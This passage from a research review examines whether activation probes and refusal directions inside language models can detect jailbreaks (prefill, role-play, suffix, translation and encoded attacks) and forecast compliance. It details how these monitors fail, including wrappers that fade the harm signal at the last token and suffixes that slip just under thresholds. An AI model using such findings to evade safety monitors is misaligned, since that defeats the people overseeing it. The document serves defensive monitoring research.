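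The direction may also represent more than harmfulness, because activations at the end of the instruction may already reflect the coming refusal. To address this, Ball and colleagues tried a second direction, averaged over all the instruction's tokens, and the drops were smaller in every model except MPT. If the original direction partly measures refusal, some of the drop is a weaker refusal signal, which would also occur if the model still recognized harm but that recognition no longer led to refusal.

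Ball and colleagues suggest that one reason for the mismatch with success rates is that registering harm doesn't always lead to refusal. A model may recognize that a request is harmful, but its refusal training may not extend to the wrapped form of the request, or its training to follow instructions may override its refusal training.

### Attacks that begin the model's answer

In a prefill attack, the attacker writes the first few words of the model's answer, agreeing to the request, and lets the model continue. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can do this. The name does not refer to the prefill pass, which processes the prompt. The attack cannot weaken the harm signal in the prompt. Each token's activations depend only on that token and earlier ones, so words added after the prompt leave the prompt's activations unchanged.

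*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* tested such an attack on 100 harmful requests. Qwen2.5-1.5B refused all of them normally and only 3% under attack. A harm probe at the last prompt token, trained on plain harmful and harmless prompts, gave average scores of 0.975 to the requests the model complied with, 0.966 to those it refused, and 0.055 to harmless prompts. Because the model refused so few requests under attack, the "refused" group is the harmful set without the attack. The first two scores are therefore similar by design, and their similarity doesn't show that harm scores fail to predict which requests a given attack will make the model comply with.

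The experiment does show that a strong harm signal at the end of the prompt isn't enough to make a model refuse. The study detected refusals by searching for stock phrases, but a closer reading of 48 answers without one found harmful content in 45, so the model was usually complying. The attack was weaker on a larger, 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, where the refusal rate fell from 98% to 24%. On Phi-3-medium, which has 14 billion parameters and heavy safety training, it fell from 100% to 15%.

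The study also used a weaker opening to test whether the harm signal matters when the attack is less overwhelming. The model refused 41 requests and complied with 29. Across pairs of one refused and one answered request, the refused request had the higher harm score in 63% of pairs at one middle layer and 72% at the best layer. Prompt length and the number of alarming words predicted refusal at or near chance (50% to 54%). As with the jailbreaks on Llama, the requests that the model answered tended to have lower harm scores, even though all the requests were harmful and the attack was the same.

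The study then searched for a direction that separates the 41 refusals from the 29 compliant answers. Across every layer and the first four tokens of the answer, no single direction had an AUROC above 0.727, while a full linear probe on the same activations reached about 0.85. With only 70 cases, the estimated gain of 0.12 is imprecise, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.33. The full probe also outperformed the best single direction by 0.06 to 0.12 in four sizes of Qwen2.5, but not in SmolLM2, a small model that refuses less reliably.

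The paper concludes that the decision is spread over many directions. That goes a little too far, because a linear probe also projects onto a single direction, given by its weights. The probe's advantage shows that the difference between two averages is a poor direction for this task. Projecting onto a standard refusal direction may therefore understate what the activations reveal. The sweep included tokens of the answer, so neither figure is clearly a prediction from the prompt alone.

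The same paper also tested how a few words could override the harm signal. Adding the harm direction back to the activations during the first half of the answer restored refusal for 42% of the harmful requests, about as many as adding it throughout the answer (41%). Adding it during the second half restored refusal for only 6%, even at double strength. Whether the model refuses therefore seems to depend on an early part of the answer.

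The forced words apparently work because a language model tends to continue whatever text it is given, and here that tendency outweighs the harm signal without needing to erase it. When the researcher cut the attention from the first words the model generated to the forced words, the refusal rate rose from 3% to 24%. Cutting an equal amount of attention to other tokens instead gave a refusal rate of 1%. Cutting attention to the forced words also reduced harmful content from 64% to 25% in the base version of the model, which has no safety training.

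### Role play and the start of the answer

Role-play wrappers change the prompt, so they could weaken the harm signal. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, measured how much of the signal remains at two places in the prompt. They took harmful requests from two benchmarks, wrote a harmless counterpart for each with the same topic and form, and put both versions into four role-play wrappers. The models refused between 41% and 99% of the harmful requests without a wrapper, depending on the model and benchmark, and at most 10% with one.

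For each place in the prompt, they subtracted the average activation of the harmless versions from that of the harmful ones. They call the result *r* for plain prompts and *δ* for wrapped ones. Their measure is the share of *r* that remains in *δ*:

$$\rho = \frac{\delta \cdot r}{\lVert r \rVert^2}$$

If ρ is 1, the wrapper has left the contrast at full strength along the original direction, and if ρ is 0, none of the contrast remains along that direction. For example, if r = (3, 4) and δ = (3, −1), then ρ = (9 − 4)/25 = 0.2.

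In the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B, most of the contrast survives at the words of the request, but little of it reaches the template tokens that open the answer, especially when the attack succeeds. When the wrapper had removed a refusal, *ρ* was 0.75 to 0.80 at the words of the request and only 0.09 to 0.14 at the template tokens. When the model still refused despite the wrapper, *ρ* at the template tokens was 0.26 to 0.30. This fits what Zhao and colleagues found by comparing the same two positions.

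Part of the gap between the positions arises because activations at the request cannot reflect wrapper text that comes later, while those at the template tokens reflect all of it. Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge this difference. They also removed the system message when they added a wrapper, except in Gemma, whose template has no system role. Gemma showed the same pattern (0.80 at the request, and 0.11 against 0.26 at the template tokens), so removing the system message doesn't explain the pattern there.

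Adding the lost contrast back to the activations at the template tokens restored refusal to 100% in some settings, but Chowdhury and colleagues built and tested that edit on the same requests. Stronger evidence comes from a test on 258 held-out pairs in Llama-3.1-8B. Replacing the outputs of three attention heads with their outputs from a prompt without the fictional scenario cut harmful compliance by 56 percentage points (50 to 63). However, steering against the scenario also raised refusals of harmless requests by 34 percentage points in Llama and 87 in Gemma. The edits therefore partly restore a general tendency to refuse, whether or not a request is harmful.

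*Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* tested a related idea without jailbreak prompts. It extracted a direction for a compliant persona by contrasting instructions to be compliant with instructions to be the opposite, then added that direction at layer 20 of Llama-3.1-8B. Refusal on 313 harmful requests fell from 97.4% to 1.6%. But 56% of the answers were degenerate (for example, incoherent), so the intervention was much more effective at stopping refusals than at producing harmful help.

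Removing the persona component at layer 20 restored refusal to 96.8%, as expected, since this largely undoes the edit at the layer where it was made. Removing it at layer 22 is more informative because the model had processed the persona further by then, and refusal still returned to 85.9%. Removing a random direction there left refusal at 1.6%. Adding the refusal direction at an earlier layer didn't help (2.6%), but adding it at layers 22 and 24 restored refusal to 65.5%. The persona seems to act after the model has computed the refusal signal, by keeping that signal from affecting the answer. Role-play prompts may not do the same thing, because a strong artificial edit may not resemble anything a prompt can produce.

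### Harm that registers during the answer

Some attacks hide the harm in the prompt, but the model still processes the harmful text it writes in its answer. Chua and colleagues therefore calculated new harmfulness and refusal directions from the first 32 tokens of answers. The harmfulness direction separates harmful answers from harmless ones. The refusal direction separates refusals from harmful answers to the same requests. They obtained these harmful answers by removing the ordinary refusal direction from the model.

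On Llama-3.1-8B, answers to persona and reworded jailbreaks scored high on both new directions, close to ordinary harmful answers, even though the reworded requests had a negative harmfulness reading at the prompt. Answers to requests disguised as code scored higher than harmless answers but much lower than answers to the other jailbreaks. Chua and colleagues took each reading at the token where that kind of attack scored highest, so the results show that the signal appears somewhere in the answer but not how early a monitor would catch it.

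Even the refusal signal returned during these answers, but the model kept complying. As with forced openings, a model that has started to comply tends to continue, and the signal returns too late in the answer to change the outcome.

HARC, their training method, tries to repair the link by making both directions active together on harmful inputs, at the prompt and during the answer. On Llama-3.1-8B, it cut the success rate of reworded attacks from 47% to 6% and that of persuasive paraphrases from 66% to 1%. The success rate of attacks disguised as code fell only from 35% to 29%, because HARC strengthens an existing harm signal and these attacks trigger only a weak one.

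The improvement on the other attacks is only limited evidence for a broken link, because ordinary refusal training on the same data, without coupling the directions, also cut the success rate of reworded attacks to 5% and of persuasive ones to 4%. HARC's clearer advantage was that it refused fewer harmless requests. On XSTest, refusals of harmless requests rose from 11% to 24% with ordinary training but fell to 4% with HARC.

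### Refusal heads and agreement heads

A model might comply because something promotes agreement, even if nothing suppresses refusal. To separate the two effects, *JailbreakScope* (He, Wang and colleagues) looked for individual attention heads that push the model towards words of refusal or agreement. It covered seven kinds of jailbreak on five Llama and Vicuna models. In Llama-2-7B, one head in layer 21 contributed most to refusing harmful prompts, and one in layer 26 contributed most to agreeing with harmless ones.

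The table gives each head's activity in Llama-2-7B, scaled so that the refusal head's activity is 1 for plain harmful prompts and the agreement head's is 1 for plain harmless ones.

| Prompt | Refusal head | Agreement head |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful | 1.00 | −0.02 |
| Plain harmless | −0.08 | 1.00 |
| Optimised suffix | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Rewriting by a second model | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Evolved template | 0.76 | 0.02 |
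| Mutated template | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| Rewritten request inside another task | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| Request encoded as code | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| Nested fiction | 0.10 | 1.00 |

He and colleagues conclude that every kind of jailbreak suppresses refusal and promotes agreement, to different degrees. Their figures for Llama-2-7B contradict this. Optimised suffixes and rewriting by a second model left the refusal head as active as on a plain harmful request, but made the agreement head almost as active as on a harmless one. Templates weakened the refusal head and barely changed the agreement head. Arditi and colleagues had found that a successful suffix greatly reduced alignment with the refusal direction, but they used a different model, Qwen 1.8B, and measured the whole activation rather than a single head.

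He et al. also trained probes to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones and applied them to the jailbreaks at every layer. In the early layers, the probes classed most jailbreaks as safe. In the last ten or so layers of Llama-2-7B, they still classed nested fiction and encoded requests as safe, but classed evolved templates and rewritten requests as harmful. So even within one model, the probes detect some successful jailbreaks and miss others.

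Across individual jailbreak prompts, the probability that the probe assigned to "safe" rose with the combined change in the two heads (more agreement, less refusal), with a correlation between 0.64 and 0.79 depending on the model. Some correlation would be expected even if the heads had no special role in jailbreaks, because He and colleagues chose the words that define refusal and agreement from the probe's direction.

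They also separated answers that comply at once from answers that open with a refusal and then give the harmful content anyway. At the same level of change in the heads, the probe was less likely to class prompts as safe when their answers opened with a refusal. In those cases the harm signal produced a refusal, but only for the first few words.

### One shared mechanism or several?

Ball and colleagues found that their vectors worked across jailbreak types, and they take this as evidence of a shared mechanism. Kirch and colleagues conclude the opposite because their probes mostly failed on attack methods absent from the training data. Both findings can be true because the two studies tested different kinds of transfer.

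As with the refusal direction, a vector that steers a model well does not necessarily predict its behaviour. Steering only has to push activations far enough towards refusal. Ball and colleagues applied their vectors only to attacks that had already succeeded, so their steering results don't show whether the vectors can distinguish those attacks from ones that fail, as a forecast must.

As an invented example, suppose a model refuses a role-play attack if some internal score is above 5 and a translated attack if it is above 2. Successful role-play attacks score 3 or 4, and failed ones score 6. Successful translated attacks score 0 or 1, and failed ones score 3. Adding 6 to the score makes the model refuse every attack of both kinds, so the intervention transfers. But a probe trained on role play learns to predict success below 5, so it predicts success for every translated attack, including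 the failures. The probe still ranks attacks correctly within each family, but its threshold is wrong for translated attacks.

There is good evidence for a shared route to refusal. Most refusals in these models seem to depend on activations that a single vector can shift, and several attacks reduce the same signals. But jailbreaks don't necessarily reach compliance in the same way. MPT's jailbreak vectors barely depend on harmfulness, the attacks that Chua and colleagues compared fall in different regions of activation space at the prompt, and suffixes and templates affect different heads in Llama-2-7B. These differences matter more for forecasting than the shared route does, because a single score for all jailbreaks will be wrong about some of them.

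### What this means for a forecast

A harmfulness reading and a refusal reading give different forecasts depending on where the attack intervenes.

| Effect of the attack | Harmfulness reading | Refusal reading at the end of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Weakens the harm signal | Low, so an alarm for high scores misses the attack | Usually low as well, because refusal normally follows harm |
| Breaks the link before the answer starts | High, so an alarm catches the attack but cannot tell success from failure | Low when the attack succeeds |
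| Forces the opening of the answer | High and unchanged | Unchanged, so it wrongly forecasts refusal |

Luo and colleagues measured outcome AUROCs from about 0.2 to nearly 0.5 for different attacks, a range that could reflect such a mixture. An attack that weakens the harm signal more in its successes than in its failures gives a value well below 0.5. An attack gives a value near 0.5 if it breaks the link or if it weakens the signal equally in successes and failures, so the value alone can't distinguish these two cases.

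Refusal readings look like the better basis for a forecast, since both a weakened harm signal and a broken link should lower them before the answer starts. The role-play results support this, because the contrast at the template tokens was two to three times as strong when the model refused. But those figures are averages over groups that the researchers formed after seeing the outcomes, so they don't show how well the reading ranks individual prompts. Chua and colleagues' reworded requests succeeded despite a raised refusal reading, and in Llama-2-7B the refusal head was fully active during successful suffix attacks. A forecast that used refusal readings without also measuring signs of agreement would miss both kinds of attack.

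Reading harmfulness and refusal together could identify a broken link between them, which should show up as high harmfulness and low refusal. It would miss a weakened harm signal, because both readings would resemble those of a harmless prompt. It also wouldn't help with answers that start as refusals and then turn harmful, because it could predict the first words correctly and still get the outcome wrong. Reasoning models pose a similar problem when their own reasoning leads them to comply.

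When an attack forces the opening words of the answer, a monitor could take its reading at those words instead of at the end of the prompt. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* tested this with a projection onto the harm probe's direction. A low projection there is not a reliable sign that the model will comply, because the reading mostly reflected the words at that position. The average projection where the answer begins was 2.80 without the attack and 0.22 with it, but it was lower still, at −0.82, when the forced opening was harmless and expressed no agreement.

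## Does it matter at which token the activations are read?

It matters a lot for jailbreaks. Most probes use only the activation at the last token of the prompt. A probe trained there on plain requests can miss a harmful request inside a jailbreak wrapper, even when the probe scores earlier tokens highly. Using every token leads to false positives, because harmless prompts usually contain a high-scoring token too.

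### Why most probes use the last token

Only the last token's activation can reflect the whole prompt, and *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) describes it as containing a summary of everything before that token. According to *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025), the boundary between prompt and answer is the only point where a chat model that answers without reasoning first can refuse or comply.

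On plain requests, probes work slightly better at the last token before the answer than at the end of the user's message. Miao, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *EmoRSS*, trained probes at both positions to tell refusals from compliant answers, using 256 harmful and harmless requests per model. At the best layer for each model, the last token gave an AUROC of 0.998 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.990 in Qwen3-8B, compared with 0.988 and 0.981 at the end of the message. The test was easy because the requests had no jailbreak wrappers and, in the same study, Llama refused every harmful request and only 17% of the harmless ones. A probe could therefore separate most refusals from compliant answers by recognising harm.

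Using the last token assumes that attention carries the harm signal there from the request, and that the signal looks the same with or without a wrapper. Neither is guaranteed, because the last activation only has to support predicting the next word. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* measured the effective number of directions that share the variance in activations at the template token where the prompt ends and the answer begins. It was between 8.6 and 14.7 in four models, compared with more than 33 at ordinary words in three of them. Many differences between requests that appear at their own words are therefore small at the template token.

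### The same requests, plain and wrapped

Doda tested the assumption with the probe design of SafeSwitch, a monitor that Han, Qian and colleagues built to predict harmful answers (*Internal Activation as the Polar Star for Steering Unsafe LLM Behavior*, 2025). The probe reduces the activation at the last prompt token to 64 numbers and uses them to classify the prompt. Doda used the released probe for Llama-3.1-8B and trained equivalents for Mistral-7B and OLMo3-7B. All three probes were trained only on plain harmful and harmless prompts.

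The test requests were harmful requests from the SORRY-Bench benchmark. Doda scored them plain and then wrapped in jailbreak templates from HarmBench, with 900 wrapped prompts per model. The table shows the share of prompts that each probe flagged at a threshold of 0.5.

| Prompts flagged | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 95.0% | 94.6% | 95.0% |
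| The same requests, wrapped | 72.2% | 86.9% | 63.6% |
| Harmless requests that sound alarming (XSTest) | 23.0% | 32.5% | 36.0% |

The probes flagged at least 96% of the plain harmful requests from two other benchmarks, so unfamiliar requests don't explain the drop. Lowering the threshold would catch more jailbreaks, but it would also raise the already high false-positive rates on XSTest.

SafeSwitch multiplies the harmfulness probe's score by a second probe's estimate that the model will comply, and it steers the model towards refusal only if the product exceeds 0.5. If the first probe gives a harmful request a score of 0.17, SafeSwitch won't steer the model towards refusal, however likely the model is to comply.

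One possible cause is that 64 numbers are too few to hold the relevant information, so Doda trained wider probes, with up to 1,024 numbers. Detection of wrapped requests rose from 72.2% to 78.0% on Llama, barely changed on Mistral (86.9% to 87.6%) and fell on OLMo3 (63.6% to 55.7%).

A better explanation is that the probes learned the wrong contrast. A 64-number probe responds only to the part of an activation that lies in a 64-dimensional slice of activation space. Doda calculated that this slice contains 9.0% to 12.6% of the squared length of the average difference between plain harmful and harmless prompts, but only 2.4% to 3.5% for the difference between missed jailbreaks and harmless prompts. A random direction would have about 1.6% (64 out of 4,096), so the probes hardly respond to whatever distinguishes missed jailbreaks from harmless prompts.

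Within the slice, caught jailbreaks differ from missed ones mostly along the direction that separates plain harmful prompts from harmless ones. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because jailbreaks were classed as caught or missed based on the probe's own output.

### A high score at the request and a low one at the end

Doda next applied the same probes to every token of the missed jailbreaks. To compare the request with the last token, Doda had to find the request inside the wrapped prompt, and calls a miss recoverable if the request's original sequence of tokens appears there unchanged. This was true of 87 of 250 misses on Llama, 65 of 118 on Mistral and 127 of 328 on OLMo3. The analysis leaves out the other 60% of misses, which would include any where the template respells or splits up the request.

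In all 279 recoverable cases, the probe's highest score within the request was above the threshold. On Llama, the score averaged 0.998 at the request and 0.174 at the last token, and on OLMo3 it averaged 0.946 and 0.121. Plain harmful prompts still averaged at least 0.889 at the last token. Doda concludes that the probe can detect the harmful request at its own tokens, but that the wrapped prompt no longer exposes the same feature at its last token.

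A high probe score somewhere in the request doesn't show that the request is harmful. The score for the request is the maximum over its tokens, and Llama's probe also averages 0.998 on harmless XSTest prompts when the maximum is taken over the whole prompt. At the last token, it averages 0.229 on the same prompts.

The role-play experiments of Chowdhury and colleagues provide better support. They included harmless requests in the same wrappers, and the harm signal still faded between the request and the template tokens. This also fits the finding by Zhao and colleagues that harmfulness is clearest at the end of the request and refusal at the end of the prompt.

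A deployed monitor couldn't easily use the request's tokens because it would have to guess where the request ends and the wrapper resumes. Doda knew the original requests and still located only 40% of them. The end of the user's message is easy to find, but in a jailbreak it may belong to the wrapper. Luo and colleagues avoided this problem by taking attention readings at a fixed place near the system prompt.

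### Taking the highest score over all tokens

Scoring every token and keeping the highest score avoids guessing which token to read, but on all three of Doda's models it flagged 100% of the harmless XSTest prompts as well as 100% of the jailbreaks.

Chance explains some of this. If each token had an independent 2% chance of crossing the threshold, a harmless 50-token prompt would cross it at least once 64% of the time. But XSTest prompts are short questions, so a false-positive rate of 100% suggests a systematic cause. A token that scores high in every prompt, such as part of the template, would produce this rate.

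Another cause is that a probe trained at one position may not work at others. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested this for truthfulness and sentiment in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They fitted a direction to activations at the last token, then scored new texts either at the last token or by the highest score over all the relevant tokens, excluding special ones. Using the highest score gave a lower AUROC in all six cases, by 0.04 to 0.10. They attribute this to activations in the middle of a text having a different average and spread from those at the end, which the fitted direction does not take into account.

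Averaging over tokens fails in the opposite way. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes on short prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They tested the probes on both short prompts and very long ones, in which a harmful request came before, after or among large amounts of harmless code.

| How the probe combines tokens | Long harmless prompts flagged | Attacks in long prompts missed | Known jailbreaks missed |
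|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 0.5% | 99.13% | 70.48% |
| Highest-scoring tokens | 43.97% | 0% | 0.8% |
| Highest average over any 10 tokens | 1.23% | 3.03% | 2.41% |

The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. In a prompt of that length, a 50-token request makes up only 1/18,000 of an average over all tokens, so its signal almost disappears. Averaging within short windows and taking the highest window average keeps the request detectable, and one odd token is less likely to trigger an alarm than if the highest single token were used.

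Even the windowed probe missed 42% of a separate set of attacks, in which another model had rewritten each request as a story. Kramár and colleagues kept only the stories that succeeded in drawing a harmful answer. This selection and the rewriting may each have made the attacks harder to detect, and the comparison doesn't separate their effects.

He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, went further and required several windows to agree. Earlier probes gave false alarms on harmless scientific text because a few technical terms scored very high. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the new rule caught about 36% more harmful exchanges than those probes. But the data included the models' answers as well as the prompts, so some of the evidence would come too late for a forecast made before the model answers.

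### Modelling the whole sequence

Doda modeled how activations typically change from token to token in plain harmful and plain harmless prompts, as an alternative to using the highest score. The method has four steps.

1. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the 64 directions along which the activations of prompt tokens vary most. Each token's activation becomes 64 numbers, its projections onto those directions.
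2. Doda fits a hidden Markov model to the sequences from harmful prompts. This model assumes that every token belongs to one of two unobserved states, that each state produces activations with its own average and spread, and that the sequence stays in a state or switches with fixed probabilities.
3. A second model of the same kind is fitted to harmless prompts.
4. A new prompt's score compares how probable its sequence is under the two models.

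For a user message of $T$ tokens, let $L_1$ be the logarithm of the sequence's probability under the harmful model, and $L_0$ the same under the harmless model. The score is

$$s = \frac{L_1 - L_0}{T}$$

Suppose a 40-token message has a log-probability of −3,000 under the harmful model and −3,060 under the harmless one. Its score is 60/40, or 1.5. Dividing by the number of tokens, $T$, keeps long prompts from getting extreme scores just because small differences add up. Doda set the threshold on the plain training prompts and did not adjust it for jailbreaks or XSTest.

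| Sequence model | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrapped requests flagged | 98.1% | 97.0% | 97.0% |
| Last-token misses now caught | 236 of 250 | 106 of 118 | 310 of 328 |
| XSTest prompts flagged | 9.5% | 15.0% | 6.0% |

On all three models, the sequence model catches more jailbreaks and raises fewer false alarms than the last-token probe. Unlike the highest-score method, it learned what activations look like throughout a prompt, so it doesn't treat a token as unusual merely because it comes mid-sentence. The 64 PCA directions also cover more of the difference between missed jailbreaks and harmless prompts, accounting for 11.5% to 33.7% of its squared length.

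A serious gap in these results is that none of the harmless test prompts had a wrapper, so the sequence model might be detecting wrappers instead of harm. Both hidden Markov models were trained only on plain prompts, and any wrapped prompt may look unusual to both. The class with the wider spread then tends to get the higher probability. For example, suppose a single value averages 0 in both classes, with a standard deviation of 1 in the harmless class and 2 in the harmful class. A value of 6 is very unlikely under either, but its log-probability is about 12.8 higher under the harmful class. If the harmful training prompts happened to vary more, the sequence model would flag unusual prompts of any kind.

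Prompt length could also matter, because longer XSTest prompts tended to score as more harmful (rank correlations of 0.30 to 0.48) and wrappers make prompts longer. Doda presents the method as a diagnostic, not a finished detector. Scoring harmless requests inside the same HarmBench templates would show how much of the 97% to 98% depends on the requests being harmful.

### Position and layer

The best position depends partly on the layer. Miao and colleagues' probes did marginally better at the end of the user's message in the early and middle layers. The last prompt token was better from layer 15 onward in Llama-3.1-8B and from layer 18 onward in Qwen3-8B, and its lead grew with depth. Han and colleagues also found that probes at the last prompt token improve in deeper layers. We would expect this if the model first represents the request at the tokens of the request itself and attention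 later moves that information to the end of the prompt.

The deepest layers may be a worse choice for jailbreaks. In a forum post about Llama-3.1-70B, Hoffend (2025) compared activations for pairs of prompts at a space token added after the prompt. For ordinary harmful requests, the difference from a harmless version grew until about layer 75 of 80, then fell by 6% to 13%. For 60 jailbreaks, it peaked at layer 66 and fell by 51%. If this difference reflects harm, a developer who chose a layer using ordinary harmful requests would choose one where the signal for jailbreaks had already weakened.

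The measurement probably doesn't isolate harm, though. In the post's jailbreak example, the supposedly harmless version is the same harmful question without the jailbreak wrapper, so the difference reflects the wrapper. Hoffend acknowledges that unusual formatting could produce the pattern and that the experiment had no harmless prompts with jailbreak formatting.

### Detecting the request is not forecasting the answer

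Doda's percentages are all detection rates for harmful requests. The study did not check which of the 900 wrapped prompts got a harmful answer, so it can't show that any of the scores predicts compliance. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026), which also detects jailbreaks from changes across tokens, states that predicting whether they succeed is out of scope.

An alarm that detects nearly every jailbreak prompt can be useless for forecasting which ones will succeed. On Llama, the sequence model flagged all but 17 of the 900 wrapped prompts. Suppose 36 of the 900 succeeded, which matches the median jailbreak success rate of 4% that Kirch and colleagues measured on that model. The alarm's AUROC for predicting success would then be 0.51 if all 17 unflagged prompts failed, and 0.26 if all 17 succeeded. The underlying score, without the threshold, might still rank the prompts usefully, but that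 needs measuring.

To test the scores against outcomes, researchers would need the three models' answers to the wrapped prompts, generated at a fixed decoding setting, and a judge's label for each answer. They could then compare how well the scores at the request, at the last token and over the whole sequence predict the same successes and failures, separately for each template. With about 36 successes, the estimates for Llama would be imprecise, so the test would need more prompts.

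Studies that use outcome labels suggest that reading activations at a later token gives better forecasts. Han and colleagues trained separate probes for whether a request is harmful and whether the model will comply, using labels from the models' real answers. When they read activations from the first few tokens of the answer instead of from the prompt, the compliance probe improved and the harmful-request probe became much worse. In reasoning models, the useful position may be the start of the reasoning. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) found that a linear probe at the first reasoning token predicted the final refusal or compliance with a balanced accuracy of 76% to 88%, far better than a classifier given only the text.

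The last token could therefore be useful for forecasting for the same reason that it is a weak detector. Mishra and colleagues found that scores at the last prompt token separated refused requests from answered ones better than scores at the end of the request did. Some of Doda's missed jailbreaks may score low at the last token because the model is about to comply. If so, a detector that catches them by using earlier tokens would discard the information needed for a forecast.

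## How many attacks does a harmfulness score catch at a fixed false-alarm rate?

If a monitor is allowed to flag 5% of harmless prompts, the best internal detector for each of four well-studied models catches 55% to 74% of attack prompts, averaged over attack families. The detectors miss almost all prompts from some families. With a 1% limit, the best average is 42%. These rates count all attack prompts, including those that would have failed. The false-alarm rate often exceeds the limit when the harmless prompts change. A threshold that flags 5% of one set may flag 20% of another.

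### Setting the threshold on harmless prompts

By design, a share α of the *m* harmless calibration prompts score above a monitor's threshold, but the false-positive rate (FPR) on real traffic will differ from α for two reasons. The calibration set is only a sample, and real traffic may contain different kinds of prompt. Luo and colleagues give a bound for each error, and together these imply

$$|\mathrm{FPR} - \alpha| \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}} + \gamma$$

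with probability at least 1 − δ. The first term covers sampling error. For δ = 0.05 it is 9.6 percentage points with 200 calibration prompts, 4.3 with 1,000 and just under 1 with 20,000. This is a worst-case guarantee, and the typical error is much smaller (a standard error of about 1.5 points for 200 prompts and a 5% limit).

The second term, γ, measures how much the scores of real harmless traffic differ from those of the calibration prompts. It is the largest gap, over all thresholds, between the shares of the two groups that score below the threshold. Collecting more calibration prompts of the same kind doesn't reduce it.

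### When the harmless traffic changes

Tehabsim and colleagues measured this second error for four internal detectors on Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B:

- MTK compares a prompt's activations, layer by layer, with those of 800 harmless and 800 malicious reference prompts.
- A linear probe learns its weights from the same 1,600 prompts.
- GradSafe uses gradients, which measure how the model's error on a given text would change if its parameters changed slightly. It compares a prompt's gradients with those of safe and unsafe examples.
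- HiddenDetect looks for refusal-related signals in the activations of layers 16 to 29.

They set each threshold twice, both times with a 5% limit on false alarms. They used 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated instruction dataset, for one calibration and about 1,000 prompts from ToxicChat, a set of real user messages to a chatbot, for the other. They then counted false alarms on 500 other harmless ToxicChat prompts.

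With the Dolly threshold, MTK flagged 11.6% to 27.2% of these prompts, depending on the model. The linear probe also went well over its limit.

| Linear probe, 5% limit | Harmless real-user prompts flagged (Dolly → ToxicChat threshold) | Attack prompts caught (Dolly → ToxicChat threshold) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 20% → 4% | 95% → 71% |
| Llama-3-8B | 12% → 3% | 88% → 68% |
| Mistral-7B | 17% → 3% | 77% → 51% |
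| Vicuna-7B | 16% → 5% | 77% → 40% |

A developer who calibrated on Dolly would therefore expect 5% false alarms and 95% detection on Llama-2, but would get four times as many false alarms. Bringing false alarms back under the limit would let through almost a third of the attack prompts.

The gap arises because Dolly prompts score lower than real users' messages. MTK and the linear probe also have 300 Dolly prompts among their harmless references, so they tend to score other Dolly prompts as harmless. Thresholds carried over better between ToxicChat and WildChat, which both contain real users' messages. Small calibration sets don't explain the gap. With 200 calibration prompts, chance could push the false-alarm rate from the intended 5% to about 9%, but most of the measured rates are higher. When Tehabsim and colleagues cut the ToxicChat calibration set to the size of the Dolly one, MTK still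 raised fewer false alarms than with the Dolly threshold.

The gap between the intended and actual false-alarm rates can be even larger at a stricter limit. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, set a probe's threshold on Vicuna-7B to flag 1% of 805 general instructions. At that threshold, the probe flagged 26% of JailbreakBench's harmless prompts, which are written as counterparts to the harmful ones. It separated the benchmark's harmful and harmless prompts well, with an AUROC of 0.933. But it also separated two collections of harmless prompts from each other with an AUROC of 0.792, so its score partly reflects the kind of text.

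A threshold can also be too strict on new data. With a 1% false-alarm limit and 500 safe calibration prompts, the harmfulness score of Luo and colleagues flagged 1.2% of similar safe prompts, close to the limit. On WildJailbreak, it flagged only 0.2% of harmless prompts and 3% of harmful ones. A threshold set for WildJailbreak would have caught 25% of the harmful prompts.

### Detection by attack family

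Tehabsim and colleagues then measured detection in each of their twelve attack families using the ToxicChat thresholds, which kept MTK's false-positive rate between 3.2% and 5.4%. The table shows MTK's detection rate for five families of 500 prompts each, with the AUROC in parentheses.

| Attack family | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template with optimised suffix | 11.4% (0.942) | 0.2% (0.918) | 100% (0.981) | 2.6% (0.850) |
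| Translation into Zulu | 3.4% (0.902) | 75.2% (0.975) | 68.8% (0.958) | 10.8% (0.866) |
| Evolved template | 93.6% (0.969) | 95.6% (0.984) | 10.8% (0.925) | 74.4% (0.961) |
| Request split into parts | 58.4% (0.922) | 86.2% (0.960) | 12.4% (0.928) | 78.8% (0.957) |
| Rewriting by a second model | 76.8% (0.936) | 82.8% (0.956) | 90.6% (0.977) | 72.6% (0.939) |

On Llama-2, MTK catches only 11.4% of template-and-suffix attacks at a threshold set for a 5% false-positive rate, although only about 5.8% of harmless prompts score higher than an average attack of this kind. The attacks have very similar scores, so most of them fall just under the threshold. Lowering it enough to raise the actual false-positive rate from 5.4% to 7.6% raises detection from 11.4% to 100%. A small change in the calibration sample could therefore decide whether the monitor catches nearly all of these attacks or very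 few.

The original prompts in this family all contain the same harmful request, so the result might have been specific to that request. Tehabsim and colleagues therefore built 850 versions with different requests, and MTK still caught only 11.2% on Llama-2 and 0.7% on Llama-3. When they removed only the suffix, detection rose to 93.5% and 96.9%, so the suffix causes most of the misses on these two models.

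Other detectors miss different families. In 11 of the 16 combinations of detector and model, at least one family of 50 or more prompts had an AUROC of at least 0.85 but a detection rate below 20%. Some failures come from poor ranking, which no threshold can fix. For example, the linear probe on Llama-3 ranks the template-and-suffix family barely better than chance (AUROC 0.586).

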